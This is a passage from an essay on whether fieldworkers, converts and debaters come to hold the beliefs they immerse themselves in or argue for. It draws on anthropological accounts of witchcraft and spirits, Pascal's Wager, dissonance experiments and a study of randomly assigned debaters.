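Yet he also suspected that anthropologists can go native after all, because the people they study transform them without their knowledge. He thought this was almost bound to happen to a sensitive person. His own example concerned God rather than witchcraft. After the Azande he lived among the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, and he said that he learned more from them about the nature of God than he had ever learned at home.

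It seems significant that this was the lesson Evans-Pritchard kept. He noticed that he was in a different position with God than with witchcraft. Someone who thinks there are no witches has to explain how other people can find them a matter of common sense. Someone who believes in God feels no such need when he meets other believers, although an atheist would. Evans-Pritchard asked why anyone should accept God and not witchcraft if the evidence for the one is no greater than for the other. He could say only that in his culture the one made sense and the other did not, and he didn't think this a very satisfactory answer. By his own description, then, an irrelevant influence determined which idea he kept. His upbringing had ruled out witchcraft but prepared him to come home with a richer idea of God.

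Evans-Pritchard advised students to study a second society if they could, because a fieldworker who knows only one can compare it only with home. The Azande had kings and princes, and they worried constantly about witchcraft. The Nuer had no significant political authority and almost no interest in witches, which made him ask what held their groups together and what they blamed for their misfortunes. It must also be harder to find witchcraft self-evident after living with people who hardly think about it.

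### Learning to notice magic

Evans-Pritchard tells us what he ended up believing but little about the stages by which he got there. Tanya Luhrmann, an American anthropologist, set out to study those stages. Before she started graduate work at Cambridge in 1981, she found a witchcraft manual in a Harvard bookshop. One of its spells for getting money involved wrapping a dime in green cloth and burying it in the backyard. In Tresch and Luhrmann's *Talking to spirits and other anthropotechnical things*, she says she wanted to repeat Evans-Pritchard's Zande study among educated people in London who practised magic.

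These magicians worked with the idea that a supernatural force exists and that a person can direct it with the mind. Some were scientists or software engineers. They joined groups as witches, kabbalists or initiates of the "western mysteries", read a great deal and performed rituals. Luhrmann published her study in 1989 and later summarised it for Marja-Liisa Honkasalo in *Interview with Tanya Luhrmann* (2017). Newcomers grew comfortable with magic through what she called "interpretive drift", a gradual, often unnoticed shift in how people interpret events as they take part in a practice.

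Newcomers began by learning what Luhrmann calls packets of interpretation, sets of ideas from astrology, tarot and the kabbalah about what to notice and what it meant. One woman performed a ritual about the sea and decided that it had worked because the people around her were crying and emotional all week. She had learned what the sea stood for and how it ought to affect people, and without that knowledge she would have seen only that her friends were upset.

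The magicians also practised an exercise called path working, in which the leader told a story while the others tried to see, hear and feel it in their imaginations. They told Luhrmann that this was hard, that some people were better at it than others, and that it changed those who kept it up. Some came to feel magical power in their bodies, and a few saw or heard things that other people didn't.

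They didn't have to decide what they thought about it all until then. Luhrmann found that people with two sets of commitments, such as a scientist who casts spells, needed a philosophy or an identity that would let them keep both. By the time they were comfortable in a group, they had complicated ideas about whether magic was real, but they worried more about practical matters, such as who had brought the chicken for the feast. According to The American Conservative's review, *Do Ideas Create Realities?*, she concludes that people stumble on new ways of living and then compose an ideology to justify them.

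If that is right, a person starts to assert the group's doctrine last, after she has learned to see the evidence as the group sees it. Checking only whether she asserts the doctrine would miss that earlier change.

Learning the signs of magic could mislead a newcomer. Suppose she knows a hundred signs, each of which occurs by chance on one day in a thousand. She will meet at least one of them about one day in ten, even if magic isn't real. Each will seem a remarkable coincidence because that particular sign is rare, and before she joined she would have noticed none of them. To judge the signs fairly, she would have to count the days on which nothing happened, but those days give her little to tell the group.

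Interpretive drift can be warranted. A trainee wine taster's interpretations drift too, and a blind tasting can test whether they have become more accurate. It is hard to think of a similar test for interpretations that come from taking part in a ritual about the sea.

### "Wow, maybe this stuff works!"

Luhrmann did what the magicians told her to do, and it affected her as well. After an early path working she felt very different, as though what she had imagined had been more than imagination. Another time, she was replaying a recent ritual in her mind during a run when she felt the magic moving through her, and her watch stopped. The magicians had warned her not to wear a watch to a ritual because it would stop.

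Luhrmann told Honkasalo that she ran home excited and wrote "Wow, maybe this stuff works!" in her field notes. She also wrote that this is the kind of experience that leads people to believe in magic. Later, during a period when she was reading a book about Arthurian England, she woke early one morning and saw six druids by the window. She now describes this as a hypnopompic experience, a dream that continues as a person wakes up.

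The two field notes show her entering the magicians' worldview and withdrawing from it at the same time. The stopped watch was much better evidence about magicians than about magic. Watches stop for ordinary reasons, and she would probably not have connected this one with a ritual if nobody had told her to. But it showed her firsthand how an ordinary event can come to look like proof.

Luhrmann's experiences did change her professional opinion. In *The anthropology of mind* (2017), she told Martin Fortier that she had expected to explain magical belief by the stories people tell and the interpretations they learn, but had to give up this explanation because it left out what people felt. One of her supervisors, Stephen Hugh-Jones, learned a similar lesson in Amazonia. He took the hallucinogen ayahuasca and saw London double-decker buses, followed by spirits. The experience permanently changed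 his explanation of why people there believe in spirits. It need not have changed his view about whether spirits exist, because ayahuasca could produce such visions whether or not they do. Luhrmann doesn't think first-hand experience is essential for understanding people, but she thinks it gives a kind of insight that nothing else can.

The American Conservative's review quotes her as saying that she was "hooked", but reports that she rejected magic in large part because "I stood to lose credibility and career by adherence." That reason would have been just as strong if magic worked. Most readers will think she came to the right conclusion, but a threat to her career is no better as evidence about magic than a tearful week after a sea ritual. When someone's beliefs survive a year of immersion, the cause may be good judgement or pressure to protect a career.

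### The grey shape in Zambia

Edith Turner, unlike Luhrmann, came to believe what the people she studied believed. In the 1950s she and her husband, the anthropologist Victor Turner, spent two and a half years among the Ndembu of Zambia. There they watched Ihamba, a healing ritual meant to remove a dead hunter's tooth that is said to travel through the patient's veins, biting. According to Howard's *Beyond Belief*, Victor Turner took the ritual for skilled social psychology mixed with hocus-pocus. He thought the healer built up tension in the group and released it by producing a tooth.

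Edith Turner returned to Zambia in 1985, after her husband Victor's death, having decided to come closer to the Africans' own experience than she had on earlier visits. At the climax of an Ihamba healing ritual, amid singing and drumming, she saw a grey, opaque blob about six inches across emerge from the sick woman's back. "Then I knew the Africans were right", she wrote. She concluded that spirit affliction was real, not a matter of metaphor, symbol or psychology.

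If harmful spirits leave the body as grey blobs, somebody watching closely might well see one. But even if they don't, she had a fair chance of seeing one that day, because she knew what was supposed to come out, had resolved to share the experience, and had thrown herself into the ritual. Strange History (2017) also quotes her remark that the ritual medicine had made her momentarily dizzy. An experience that is nearly as likely without spirits as with them is too weak as evidence to take anyone from doubt to knowledge in an afternoon.

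Turner's answer was that the dizziness might have released a real but rarely used faculty, and she insisted that she had seen the thing with her own eyes. The dispute is then about whether medicine, drumming and full participation distort perception or improve it, which is also the disagreement about the agnostic at Briggs's university. The vision can't settle it, because anyone who doubts the faculty will also doubt what she saw with it.

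It would be better evidence if several observers had seen a spirit and each described it before talking to one another, or if a vision had correctly predicted something. Turner offers some material of this kind, but it is weak. In July 1987, at a workshop on shamanism in Virginia, she had a vision of a television screen filled with dark red internal organs. Four months later, in an Alaskan village, she watched a woman cut open a seal. Two days after that, she realised these were the organs she had seen. But she had not predicted a seal, and in four months a person sees many things that might match a dark red shape on a screen.

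Her time in Alaska looks much like interpretive drift. She spent a year there listening to and believing stories of visions, rescues and healings, and found that such things happened to her about as often as to her neighbours. When the wind turned in the whalers' favour just after a visiting BBC film-maker left, one hunter said the whale could change the weather. She wrote that she and the whole village understood it that way.

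Other fieldworkers have had equally vivid experiences and not believed them. Bowie retells how James Clifton, while studying the Potawatomi in Kansas, went to meet a man reputed to be a wizard. The man kept him waiting for much of the day. When their eyes finally met, Clifton saw a huge eagle fly out of the sun at his face, and he fell backwards over a milk box. When he looked up, he saw only the old man, with a hint of a sneer. Clifton concluded that he had been thirsty, nervous, suggestible and half blind from the sun, and that the wizard had planned it. He came away with great respect for the man's power over other people's perceptions, a belief that his evidence roughly supported.

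Paul Stoller, at the other end of Bowie's range, apprenticed himself to Songhay sorcerers in Niger. He came to believe in his own occult powers and in other people's power to harm him, and he eventually fled the country because he feared a sorcerer he had once offended. He says his seventeen-year association with the Songhay slowly changed how he thought. Turner, however, changed her mind at a single ritual, and Clifton kept his old beliefs after a startling experience, so the strength of the experience can't be what determines whether someone's beliefs change.

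Turner also raised the most obvious objection herself. Cultures disagree about what spirits are like and what they do, so a fieldworker who believes all her hosts will contradict herself. She replied by asking whether such subject matter is logical at all, and whether anyone has the right to force it into a logical framework. This protects her belief from contradiction but also leaves it without support, because nothing can support a claim that is compatible with everything. Her case is stronger when she claims only that spirits of some sort exist, and cites the many sensible people in many countries who report them. But we would also expect such agreement if human minds everywhere respond in similar ways to trance, drumming and practice, as Luhrmann's work suggests they may.

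### Drawn in without converting

Stoller found that nobody could take part in sorcery from a neutral position. The French ethnographer Jeanne Favret-Saada had already discovered this in north-western France. In *Being affected* (2012), she explains that she worked there between 1969 and 1972 and called the area only the Bocage, or hedgerow country, to keep the media away. She told the French journal *Pratiques* (2011) that earlier researchers on witchcraft had never attended a dewitching, the procedure for lifting a spell. They had relied on stories from peasants whom no witch had ever attacked, and had presented these as peasant beliefs.

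As long as she asked questions like a scientist, people wouldn't talk to her about witchcraft either. According to Bowie, this changed when the family she lived with decided that she was an "unwitcher", though not a very powerful one. She had not chosen this role, but the family did not believe that anyone could be just an observer. From then on people spoke to her as someone involved, and she later sought training from an established unwitcher.

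Yet Favret-Saada did not come to believe in witches. She concluded that witchcraft existed even if witches did not, because the accusations, fear and cures were real and dominated people's lives. When she wrote for other academics, she described witchcraft as a remedial institution. It helped people who had inherited a family farm take control of it, which usually meant disinheriting their brothers and sisters.

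Favret-Saada's case separates deep involvement from belief, which talk of going native tends to confuse. She could not have got her evidence without becoming deeply involved. But the evidence was about what bewitched people go through and what unwitchers do for them, so she could learn to see witchcraft very differently without changing her mind about whether witches exist. It may have helped that she noticed what was happening to her. Her role did not end when she left the Bocage, because readers of her 1977 book went on sending her requests, as she reports in *Death at your heels* (2012).

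### Is it biased to refuse?

Katherine Ewing thinks that fieldworkers who hold back in this way should ask why they do. Her article *Dreams from a Saint* (1994) is about the dreams she had during fieldwork in Pakistan among Sufis, who follow the mystical tradition in Islam. In the most important one, as Howard retells it, a saint had promised to come to Ewing while she slept. That night she dreamed that a white horse approached her, and she felt something touch her thumb so distinctly that she sat up in bed. The young woman in the next bed, who had been critical of the saint, said at once that it had been him. Ewing marvelled aloud at the power of suggestion, but the touch continued to haunt her.

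She had heard similar stories before, including some from Pakistanis who had studied abroad and said that their saint had helped them with their exams. She recorded these as facts about the Pakistani idea of the self and classed them as "magical thinking". But she was unsettled when she mentioned the dream to a Pakistani psychiatrist who shared her training in psychology, and found that he was seriously interested in it.

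Ewing came to think that much of the gulf between anthropologists and the people they live with comes from the taboo on going native. The anthropologist refuses to consider that her hosts might know something about the world that she doesn't. Ewing calls this refusal "a hegemonic act" because it implicitly imposes Western terms on the relationship.

There are two complaints here, one about respect and one about evidence. It may well be insulting to live in someone's house and treat everything she says about God as data about her, but how respectful an opinion is doesn't determine whether it is true. Bowie tells of a village elder in Papua New Guinea who asked an anthropologist whether he believed in the ancestors. Missionaries were pressing the elder to convert, and the anthropologist would have loved to reassure him, but he said no. Bowie suspects that the elder wanted to know whether the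 ancestors still had any power, which would have been easier to answer kindly. But if he did mean to ask whether they existed, a comforting lie would not have been respectful.

Ewing's complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss. Someone who has decided beforehand that no dream, cure or prophecy will count as evidence learns nothing by remaining unconvinced. The taboo also carries professional penalties for believers, whether or not they are right. Ewing is therefore correct that refusing to believe can be a bias, but it doesn't follow that the saint visited her. Correcting a bias takes a person to the credence that the evidence supports, which may be very close to where she started. The saint had told Ewing what to expect, and a promise like that could easily bring on a dream whether or not he had any power to visit her. The horse in her dream was also identified as a saint only when her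 neighbour interpreted it.

### Suspending judgement

The usual compromise is methodological agnosticism, under which the researcher neither affirms nor denies that spirits exist and studies only what people say, do and experience. Meyer Fortes, a leading British anthropologist, defended a version of it in 1980, arguing that theologians must believe, whereas anthropologists "cannot but be agnostic" if they want to be objective (quoted in Willerslev and Suhr). Luhrmann takes this approach today with people who say they hear from God, studying what the experience is like without judging whether God has spoken.

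Methodological atheism, a related approach, requires the researcher to explain religion without appealing to the truth of any religious claim. In practice the two are hard to keep apart. Howard's example is Emma Cohen, who spent eighteen months studying spirit possession in Belém, Brazil. Cohen says her explanations hold whether or not the spirits are real, since what people think about spirits is located in human minds either way. At one ceremony, a possessed healer sucked at a woman's neck and spat thirteen catfish bones into a bowl Cohen was holding. Howard complains that Cohen explains at length why ideas of spirits spread but says very little about where the bones came from.

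The complaint is fair, even to a reader who suspects that the healer had the bones in his mouth all along. An anthropologist can investigate whether a man has hidden fish bones in his cheek, though perhaps not whether spirits exist, so staying agnostic about both questions means ignoring evidence. James Lett goes much further and argues that anthropologists have a duty to investigate religious claims and to announce that all of them are either false or untestable. Bowie replies that Lett's definition of religion guarantees this conclusion, and she seems to be right about that. Lett and Howard agree on almost nothing else, but both think that anthropologists can't avoid the question of truth by setting it aside. Evans-Pritchard thought so too, because a writer who finds witchcraft incredible has to explain something that a believer doesn't.

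Willerslev and Suhr would replace agnosticism with what they call "methodological faith", a willingness to embrace experiences one can't explain. While starving in a log cabin in Siberia with a young hunter named Ivan, Willerslev dreamed that he drank the milk and ate the flesh of a woman with a child. He then went out and shot a moose cow, rich with milk, and her calf. When he pressed Ivan to explain, Ivan said that one has to let go of proof, since there is none. We would expect starving men to dream about food and hunters to go after whatever they find, so the coincidence is not very strong evidence for anything. The advice to embrace a paradox also does little to help a visitor decide how much to believe.

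The Siberian hunters don't believe everything they dream, and the Muslim exorcists whom Suhr studied in Denmark keep questioning their own diagnoses. Willerslev and Suhr therefore object to Turner that flatly declaring that spirits exist is as overconfident as denying it. This should worry any convert, because if the hosts' credence in spirits is, say, 0.7, a guest who goes home certain is more confident than they are and so hasn't adopted their worldview.

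Agnosticism works well enough as a rule about what to publish, and it lets believers and unbelievers use each other's results. But it can't do much about gradual changes in what an anthropologist believes. Even if she decides not to use the existence of spirits as a premise, she can't avoid having some degree of confidence, high or low, that they exist. If that confidence rises over a year in the field, neutral writing will hide the change from her readers, and possibly from herself.

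### How many come home unchanged?

Anthropologists do seem to keep quiet about their own religious lives. When Bowie emailed some twenty colleagues who study religion, Natalie Tobert replied that she had long been involved with shamanic practices but had left any personal experience out of her master's dissertation. Ewa Klekot, who studies Christian art, had never written about her own religious relationship with the people she studied because she feared readers would misunderstand.

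We can't tell from these accounts how often fieldwork changes belief. None of these writers counts the fieldworkers who lived with believers for two years and came home with their beliefs unchanged, and such people have little reason to write an article about it. Ten striking accounts could come from fifty fieldworkers or from five thousand. Fear for their careers keeps some converts from publishing, while editors and readers who enjoy a good story about a spirit increase the number of published accounts. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

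The anthropologists who write about this are also unusual in other ways. Luhrmann was fascinated by witchcraft before she met a witch, and Turner went back to Zambia meaning to get closer. Evans-Pritchard is the only main witness here who did not seek out what he came to half believe, so his testimony deserves more weight than its few paragraphs suggest. But he was describing himself from memory, with no record of what he believed when he arrived.

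In *On Anthropological Findings*, Luhrmann recalls describing to a group of scientists in Chicago how prayer changes what people experience. They objected that she had anecdotes, not data. This annoyed her so much that she ran an experiment.

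## Does acting or arguing as if one believed produce belief?

Luhrmann wanted to find out what prayer does to the people who practise it. Pascal was sure that religious practice could cure unbelief, and he recommended it in the *Pensées*, his notes for a defence of Christianity that was unfinished when he died in 1662.

Pascal's prescription comes at the end of his Wager, which argues that believing in God is the best bet, because anyone who gives God's existence some chance can win infinite happiness by believing and can lose only something finite. The Wager offers no evidence that God exists. Pascal then imagines a reader who accepts this argument but still can't believe, and who asks, "What, then, would you have me do?" Pascal replies that his passions are keeping him from believing and that more proofs won't help. He advises the man to learn from people who were once in his position and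 who began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said.

Whether attending mass would also produce belief in a visitor who only wants to understand Catholics depends on how the practice is supposed to work.

### Why a reward can't buy a belief

Jones (1998) argues in *Religious Conversion, Self-Deception, and Pascal's Wager* that a person can't form a belief if she can see that she would be holding it for the sake of a reward. Someone offered a large sum to believe that the earth is flat may want the money badly and still be unable to believe it. Pascal's Wager has the same problem, since it may make its readers want to believe in God but gives them no reason to think that God exists.

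In *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief*, Davis imagines a millionaire who offers him a million dollars to believe sincerely that a twenty-foot rhinoceros with pink polka dots is hiding in the college gymnasium. The millionaire would check his belief with an infallible lie detector. Davis suspects that he would fail however hard he tried.

But a person can act on her wish to believe, and her actions may then change what she thinks. Davis takes Pascal to claim that this will probably work, given enough time, if four conditions hold:

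- Reason can't settle whether the claim is true.
- The person strongly wants to believe it.
- She sees that believing it is in her interest.
- She acts as if she believed it.

The rhinoceros fails the first condition, since anybody can look in the gymnasium. Davis thinks the existence of God meets it.

In a passage that Jones quotes, Pascal calls the will one of the chief organs of belief, because it keeps the mind looking at the side of a thing that the will prefers, and the mind judges by what it sees there. On this view, going to mass would produce belief partly by changing what a person focuses on.

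Davis adds some measures that Pascal didn't mention. The unbeliever could spend time with believers, commit herself publicly, talk to intelligent defenders of the faith and read the great theologians. She could also look for new interpretations of whatever makes her doubt, and never question the religion's central claims. The conversations and books might give her real evidence, but refusing to question would protect any doctrine equally well, true or false. Davis points out that nobody has time to consider all the evidence, so everyone has to choose what to consider. But someone who has deliberately skipped the objections knows that her selection favored belief, and she should trust her conclusion less because of it.

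The curious visitor acts as if she believed but has no wish to believe. Davis says only that his four conditions together are enough to produce belief. He leaves open the question that matters most to the visitor, which is whether practice can produce belief without the wish to believe.

### Brainwashing or preparation

The philosopher Antony Flew thought Pascal was recommending something disreputable. Jones quotes him as saying that a reader persuaded by the Wager thinks it "madly imprudent not to brainwash yourself into conviction". J. L. Mackie agreed that a person can acquire beliefs in this indirect way, and he objected to the method because it works. He called it playing tricks on oneself and said it did violence to one's reason.

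Pascal's wording encourages this reading. He tells the unbeliever that religious practice "vous abêtira", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* translates literally as "will make you a beast". English translators have rendered it as "deaden your acuteness", "make you more docile", "blunt your cleverness" and "stupefy you". A. J. Krailsheimer, who chose "docile", explained in a footnote that the word means to act unthinkingly and mechanically, and so to become more like the beasts. In W. F. Trotter's translation, reprinted by Lumen Learning, the unbeliever answers, "But this is what I am afraid of", and Pascal asks him what he has to lose.

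Pascal's unbeliever could lose his judgement by acting as if he believed. Pascal's defenders can reply that the next lines are about the passions, which he calls the man's stumbling-blocks and which practice is supposed to weaken. If pride or love of pleasure has been distorting the man's judgement, a duller and more obedient life might improve it. However, when Pascal says that reason already leads the man towards belief, the reason he has just given is the Wager, an argument about the man's interests. Overcoming the passions that resist this argument would therefore not bring him any closer to knowing whether God exists.

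Jones thinks Flew ignores most of the *Pensées*. Much of the book is about miracles and fulfilled prophecies, which Pascal regarded as evidence for Christianity. He thought this evidence was good enough to make belief reasonable but not to convince an unbeliever. Jones points out that these are different, since a person can see that there is evidence for each of two incompatible claims without being convinced of either.

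On Jones's reading, the unbeliever prepares herself through religious practice and also studies the evidence, and God's grace then convinces her of what she had only understood before. Pascal's own conversion, in November 1654, came at the end of a day of prayer and meditation, although he doesn't tell his readers to expect anything so dramatic.

Jones proposes a test to show that this isn't self-deception. A self-deceiver can't correctly explain how she came to her belief and still keep it. Someone who paid a hypnotist to make her believe in God could not keep believing while admitting that the hypnotist was the reason. Jones thinks the same is true of someone who believes only because she made a habit of acting like a believer. But a convert can say that God showed her the force of the prophecies, and this explanation supports her belief because it could be true only if God exists.

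But she might give this explanation even if habit alone had produced her belief. She would be sincere but wrong about where the belief came from, so it would survive. A convert to any other religion could just as sincerely credit that religion's god. Passing Jones's test therefore shows at most that a person isn't knowingly fooling herself. Failing it is more informative. If a visitor writes down everything that led to her new belief, including the singing and the company, and the belief then seems less plausible to her, she has good reason to distrust it.

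### The same evidence and lower standards

Warman and Efird, in *After Pascal's Wager*, defend Pascal's method without relying on grace. In their example, Sally is an agnostic who finds the evidence about God inconclusive. The Wager persuades her to join a religious community and to accept that God exists, though she doesn't yet believe it. Over time she picks up the community's way of weighing evidence, and she comes to believe because the evidence she already had is good enough by the community's standards.

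They suggest that people demand more evidence when a mistake would have worse consequences. Two colleagues, Ainsley and Hector, have fairly good evidence that some cookies in a café contain no peanuts. Ainsley wrongly thinks that Hector is allergic, so he won't commit himself. When Hector says that he has no allergy, Ainsley comes to believe that the cookies are free of peanuts, although he has learned nothing new about them. Similarly, before Sally joins, she dreads being duped about God and drifting away from her family and friends. Once her friends are believers, being wrong would be much less embarrassing.

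Whether this excuses Sally depends on what happened to her credence. Suppose it stayed at 0.6. As an outsider, she wouldn't have called anything a belief if her credence in it was below 0.9, but as a member she requires only 0.55. She now says she believes in God, but she thinks God is no more likely to exist than she did before, so she has made no unwarranted change of credence.

But Warman and Efird also say that Sally comes to find the arguments for God compelling and the objections weak. That would presumably raise her credence, perhaps to 0.9. The cookie example can't justify such a rise, because Hector's good health makes it safer to be wrong about peanuts without making the cookies any less likely to contain them.

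Warman and Efird also answer Daniel Garber, who worried that other practices would have led to other beliefs. If Sally had studied the Talmud and kept kosher, she might have become an Orthodox Jew, and with a local coven she might have come to believe in witchcraft. Diderot made a similar complaint about the Wager itself, saying that an imam could use it just as well. Warman and Efird reply that many respectable beliefs depend on accidents. Someone who took a course on British history might not otherwise have known that Parliament passed the Secret Ballot Act in 1872, but that is no reason for them to doubt the date. The reply works for history because no equally good course teaches that Parliament passed the Act in 1850. In religion there are many such rival courses, so Sally is in much the same position as Cohen when he was choosing between Oxford and Harvard.

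### William James's complaint

William James objected to the spirit of the procedure. In a passage of "The Will to Believe" that Davis quotes, he says that a faith adopted after "such a mechanical calculation" would lack the inner soul of real faith. He adds that if he were God, he would probably take particular pleasure in denying such believers their reward.

Davis replies that Pascal was writing for people stuck between belief and unbelief, and that faith that begins selfishly may become sincere. He concedes that these converts could be especially prone to a nagging doubt that they believe only because they hypnotised themselves. He thinks Pascal expected later religious experiences to remove this doubt.

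James's complaint is about what would please God, but it also applies to people who only want to understand. Someone who takes part in mass without conviction, while observing the results with detachment, may never learn what mass is like for a person who means it. To learn that, she probably has to let herself be moved, which also puts her beliefs at risk.

A visitor needn't pretend to believe, though. Davis dislikes recommending hypocrisy, so he suggests that an unbeliever who follows Pascal's advice should say openly that she doesn't believe and hopes to learn how. A visitor can avoid dishonesty by being equally frank about her own purpose, but that won't stop the practice from affecting her.

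Wanting to believe is not enough to produce belief. Davis describes one of his students, whom he calls Peter, a minister's son who envied his parents' faith and asked how he could come to share it. After many long conversations, Peter was as sceptical as ever. But Davis doesn't say whether Peter tried living as a believer, as Pascal advised. A proper test of that advice would require many people like Peter, with half randomly assigned to attend mass for a year.

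### A month of prayer

Luhrmann's experiment had this form, but its participants were already Christians. For *"Lord, Teach Us to Pray"* (2013), she, Howard Nusbaum and Ronald Thisted randomly assigned volunteers to different recordings, to be used regularly for a month. Some recordings guided them through a kind of prayer in which they imagined the sights and sounds of being inside a scene from scripture. Others contained lectures on the Gospels. Afterwards, those who had practised the imaginative prayer reported more vivid mental images, and more unusual sensory experiences, than those who had heard the lectures.

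Because the volunteers were randomly assigned, the results are unlikely to mean only that people with vivid imaginations like to pray. The experiment supports what the London magicians had told Luhrmann, that such exercises change the people who keep them up. But it didn't test whether practice converts anyone, since the volunteers already believed and the main results concern what they experienced.

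Whether the experiences are evidence for God is a further question. If God speaks to people who pray, practice might well help them notice. If there is no God, a month of exercising the imagination should still make it more vivid. Suppose that 40% of people who did the training would sense a divine presence if God exists, and 35% would if he doesn't. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratio is only 1.14, and a visitor who had such an experience should raise her credence that God exists from 0.10 to about 0.11.

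A believer could object that training also helps people see things through a telescope, and nobody concludes that the moons of Jupiter are imaginary. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks a psychological explanation of prayer refutes religion. But other people can check what a trained astronomer sees. Researchers could test prayer by using the same exercises to train people to sense a being the researchers had invented. If people sensed the invented being as easily as God, sensing God would be very weak evidence that he was there.

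The experiment is more useful for someone trying to understand Christians. An outsider might have assumed that people who say they have heard God's voice are lying or ill. She can now see how an honest, healthy person might come to say it, and can do so without changing her own mind about God.

### A dollar for a lie

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how arguing for a view affects the speaker's own opinion. In *The influence of role playing on opinion change* (1954), Irving Janis and Bert King had students give informal talks from an outline while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the position in the talk than the listeners did. Both groups had encountered the same main points, so it seemed that delivering an argument persuades people more than hearing it.

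Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith then ran a more famous experiment, *Cognitive consequences of forced compliance* (1959). Their participants spent a long time on a very boring task. Some of them then agreed to tell the next person that it was enjoyable, for either $1 or $20. Later they all rated the task from −5 to 5. Those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher than people who had told no lie, while those paid $1 rated it 1.8 points higher.

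Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they think. Someone paid only a dollar to lie lacks the excuse that $20 would give her, so she eases the discomfort by deciding the task wasn't so bad. If that is what happened, the change was unwarranted, because the participants already knew what the task was like, and telling a stranger it was fun gave them no new evidence.

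Davis cites dissonance theory in support of Pascal, but the theory fits Pascal's case poorly. On Festinger's explanation, people who act against their opinions for the smallest reward change those opinions most. Pascal's unbeliever goes to mass in the hope of an infinite reward, which gives him ample justification for acting against his opinions. A visitor who goes freely and expects nothing in return would be at greater risk of changing her beliefs.

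David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) have since put the theory to a severe test in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, which studied 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the experimenters had emphasised that they were free to choose. Others wrote one with little choice, and a third group wrote about something neutral. According to the theory, people who feel that they chose to contradict themselves should change their attitudes more, because they have more dissonance to reduce. The researchers found no significant difference in attitude change between those with more choice and those with less.

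But people who had argued against their own opinion did end up closer to the position they had defended than people who had written about the neutral subject. The replication therefore weakens the dissonance explanation but not the simpler claim that arguing for a view moves people towards it. It didn't vary the payment, so Festinger and Carlsmith's result with the two payments still rests on a few dozen students in 1959.

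### Debaters who get their side by lot

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied debaters at four international competitions, because essays written in a laboratory have little to do with the writers' lives. Two of the competitions were held in Munich and Rotterdam, and the Amsterdam and London School of Economics competitions were held online during the pandemic. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and debated 19 motions between them. They wanted to win and had been debating for more than two years on average.

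At such competitions the organisers announce a motion and assign each team at random to propose or oppose it. The debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, before a debate that lasts about an hour. Schwardmann and colleagues questioned them at the start of the competition, again after the preparation time, and once more when the debate was over. They measured three things:

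- **Beliefs about facts.** Debaters gave the probability that some statement useful to one side was true. One motion regretted the European Union's introduction of free movement. For that one, they judged whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought that the Schengen Area did the United Kingdom more harm than good.
- **Confidence in the case.** They gave the probability that the proposing side would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Their own debate didn't count, so belief in their own talent shouldn't have affected the answer.
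- **Donations.** They divided up to ten euros between a neutral charity and one that supported a side of the motion.

Accurate answers to the first two kinds of question improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

At the start of the competition, future proposers and opposers had the same beliefs about the facts. Fifteen minutes of preparation made their beliefs diverge. The table shows how much more the proposers favoured the motion than the opposers did.

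| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about facts | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence in the case | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points (online only) |
| Donations | 0.10 of a step on a nine-step scale | 0.20 of a step |

Before the debate, the gaps in factual belief and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The gap in donations was small enough to be due to chance.

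Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about 21% of the average in the laboratory studies that the researchers could compare. The difference may be partly because journals prefer large effects and laboratory researchers can choose disputes likely to produce them. The topic matters a great deal in debating too. The effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average for a motion about using private military companies against terrorists, and close to zero for several others.

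The researchers found no clear change in any of the gaps after people had spent an hour hearing the other side, although they could have missed a modest one. Online, debaters could name 2.8 arguments for the opposing side before the debate and 3.5 afterwards. The debates did, however, narrow the gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters from 4.6 points to 1.4. Many people were arguing against their own politics, so the debate gave them reason to defend their assigned side but not their political one. When the researchers asked about the facts again at the end of the qualifying rounds, on the second day, the effect was still 80% as large as it was straight after the debates.

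Online, raising the prize for accuracy from 5 euros to 50 made no difference to the gap in factual beliefs either. It roughly halved the gap in confidence, but this could easily have been chance. More experienced debaters showed about half as large an effect on factual beliefs, but just as large an effect on confidence. People in the debating world evidently know about the effect, but debaters still show it. Adjudicators, who are usually experienced debaters themselves, predicted online gaps of 10.5 points for facts and 7.7 for confidence, and the actual gaps were 7.8 and 7.2.

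These gaps measure how far apart the two sides ended up. Comparison with the adjudicators suggests that proposers and opposers moved equally. If so, each debater moved three or four percentage points, from 0.50 to about 0.54.

### Was the shift unwarranted?

Because sides were assigned at random, we can tell whether the debaters' beliefs changed too much. A debater's assigned side is no evidence of whether the facts favour the motion. She may think of an excellent argument while preparing, but she knows she was looking for arguments on that side and can allow for it. If all the debaters had done this properly, proposers and opposers would have had the same beliefs on average. Their averages were seven points apart, so the debaters on at least one side had moved too far.

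The shift also fails van Fraassen's test, because a debater can predict which way her beliefs will move as soon as she hears which side she is on, when she has no evidence yet that would justify moving them.

Dorst might defend the debaters. Looking for an argument is rather like looking for the hidden word in one of his puzzles, so the beliefs of two people who search on opposite sides could diverge even if both reasoned well. But Dorst's defence requires that the search makes people more accurate by their own lights, and these debaters don't seem to have become more accurate. Their answers gave them about a 65% chance of winning the prize, compared with 69% for adjudicators who answered the same questions without a side to defend, though adjudicators may know more to begin with.

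### Looking for arguments on one side

During the preparation time, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues call this a biased investment in arguments. It is acceptable in a debater, who is supposed to make her own case. But she makes a mistake if she later judges the motion by the arguments she has, as though she had looked equally hard for arguments on both sides.

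If a debate motion has five good arguments on each side, a proposer who looks only for arguments in favour might find all five and happen to think of just two objections. Five against two makes her case look strong, and an opposer who has prepared the same way will think the opposite case just as strong. Each could correct the mistake by remembering that she had looked for arguments on only one side.

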